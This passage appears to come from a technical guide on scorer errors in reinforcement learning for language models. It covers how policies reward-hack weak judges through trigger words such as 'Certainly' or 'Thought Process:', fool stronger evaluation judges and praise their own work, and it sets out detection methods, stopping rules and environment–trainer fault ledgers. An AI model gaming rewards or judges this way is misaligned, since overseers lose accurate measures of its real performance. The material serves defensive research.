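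Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, this share rose steadily from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while scores under GPT-OSS-120B were still rising at the end of training.

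Gupta and Joshi argue that such results mostly fit together once the type of error is taken into account. Their survey includes several experiments that changed the type or amount of error on purpose:

| Error in the scorer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reverses the reward on 40% of questions at random | 72.0% correct, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Uses the model's own mistakes as reference answers for 10% of questions | loses 1.5 points |
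| The same for all questions | loses 9.8 points |
| Accepts wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | stalls at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | falls to 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% |

Random errors mostly slow learning, because the model can't find a way of answering that reliably triggers them. The last two rows come from arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, where the model could earn the reward by learning to produce a trigger word. The damage depended on how often the model already produced that word and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger word that earned the reward only half the time did not cause this damage.

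The effect of scorer errors depends on more than their type. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the scorer reversed 30% of rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. The survey also reports conflicting advice on whether to minimize false positives or to maximize $J$, which counts both kinds of error equally. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it isn't clear how far the pattern extends to other models.

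Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the disagreement may also come from differences in how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The scorer always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed fixed, but they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the scorer accepted. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs.

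This happens because the same model parameters produce the answers to every problem. Scoring a particular wrong answer on one problem therefore changes its probability on all of them, lowering it if the answer is rejected and raising it if the answer is accepted. The shared wrong answer became much more dominant at a higher learning rate. The model is far too small to establish what happens in large ones, but this explanation fits the other evidence. In the task where Zhang's weak tests most persistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different. By contrast, one judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey gave credit for opening with "Thought Process:" on any question, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up containing only those words.

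This helps an author decide what to repair first. A lookup program needs a new table for every task, but a remark such as "all instructions are followed" can fool a judge on any prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

Zhang's study describes a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. Zhang samples 16 answers per task from the untrained model and, among the answers that pass the usual tests, measures the share that fail stronger tests. This share predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

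### What to watch during a run

Detecting reward hacking requires measuring correctness separately from the training reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the signature of hacking as a rising reward with falling correctness.

**Component scores and length** are the first things to check because they take almost no extra work to track. TRL logs the mean and spread of each reward function passed to it separately, along with answer length, the share of answers cut off at the limit, and the share of answers in groups where every answer got the same reward. Scores read from OpenEnv's components need clearing before each answer, or skipped components will keep their old values. A jump in length is a reason to look at the outputs, even if the reward is rising.

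**Held-out criteria** test whether the policy is getting better at the task or only at satisfying the rubric. The developer writes criteria that never enter the reward and has a judge from a different model family apply them to prompts kept out of training. The developer has to run this check often. In the medical experiment with a weighted sum, the score on separate physician criteria fell by 20 points in the first 50 steps while rubric coverage rose.

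Checking every 25 steps adds little to the cost of judging. A check with 300 prompts and ten criteria each takes 3,000 judge calls. The training run in the earlier example makes 8,000 calls per step, or 200,000 between checks, so the check adds 1.5% to the cost. If the check used a judge that cost ten times as much per call, it would add 15%.

A different judge can still share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to give answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Another study in the survey estimates that nine leading judges provide only about two independent votes. The rubric can also be the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their stronger judge, judges comparing whole answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. A comparison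 without a rubric is therefore worth including in the held-out check.

**Reading outputs** catches problems that no criterion describes. A trick that appears in 5% of answers has a 79% chance of appearing in a random sample of 30 and a 95% chance in a sample of 60. The developer should also read the answers on which the two judges disagree most and the highest-scoring answers, where Huang and colleagues found the model praising its own work.

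**The rules for stopping** belong in writing before the run starts, because a rising reward curve makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. These thresholds are only examples:

| Measurement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Held-out score | stop if it is 5 points below its best at two checks in a row |
| Important component | pause if it falls while the total rises |
| Mean answer length | pause and read outputs if it grows by half |
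| Answers in groups with no spread | pause if above 80% |
| Crashes, timeouts and unreadable verdicts | pause if above 1% |

If answers meet a held-out criterion half the time, the rate measured on 300 prompts has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. A single drop of 5 points could therefore be chance, which is why the first rule requires two checks.

After stopping, the developer goes back to the checkpoint with the best held-out score and repairs the scorer before continuing. The training reward doesn't help in choosing a checkpoint. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, even in the two where the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

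The paper also proposes a check that needs no judge. The policy answers prompts while it can see the rubric, and the developer compares how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores stopped improving. The check could give early warning between more expensive ones, but it can't detect a bad rubric, because a policy can learn bad criteria just as well.

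### One scorer or two

Using one scorer for training and evaluation is convenient because developers maintain only one piece of code. If the scorer is a reliable program check, such as one that tests whether a form contains the required fields, a second implementation may add little.

Losing an independent check is more serious when the scorer relies on judges or incomplete tests. Zhang's original tests would have given a higher success rate than the extra tests for the same model, and their results alone would not have shown why. A sensible compromise is for training and evaluation to share the code that runs and combines checks, but to reserve some prompts, some criteria and one judge for evaluation. If developers use those held-out results to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to release, they have indirectly selected the model for doing well on them. The final reported result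 should then come from another set that nobody consulted during the run.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

A correct score can also get lost or altered on its way to the training code, for example when the scorer and the training code run on different machines. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested how easily developers would notice such faults. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and deliberately changed the data passed between the environment and the trainer. Some faults replaced a reward with zero, the previous step's reward or another environment's reward.

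Learning curves missed most of the faults. Unless the fault affected every value, a threshold on improvement caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and a comparison with ten normal runs caught at most 21%. When every reward became zero, the logged return for the pendulum task was 0, the best possible score, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Gou and Lu's solution is a step ledger. The environment and the trainer each record what they sent and received, and a program compares the two records step by step. It caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it and raised no false alarms. This is true almost by definition, because they define a fault as a difference between the records. The more informative result is that the ledger added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum task.

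Most of the faults did little damage to the final policy. The experiments used simple control tasks and PPO, an older training method, so they can't show how much such faults would harm a language model. GRPO has one weakness that makes a ledger attractive. If a bug gives each answer the score of the next answer in its group, the group's mean and spread stay the same, so the reward log looks normal while the policy learns from mismatched scores.

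For a composed scorer, the environment can store each answer's identifier, component scores and total, and the trainer can store the identifier and the reward it used. Comparing the two records will expose swapped, missing and outdated scores. This comparison can't detect a score that was already wrong when the environment sent it, so the held-out criteria are still needed.
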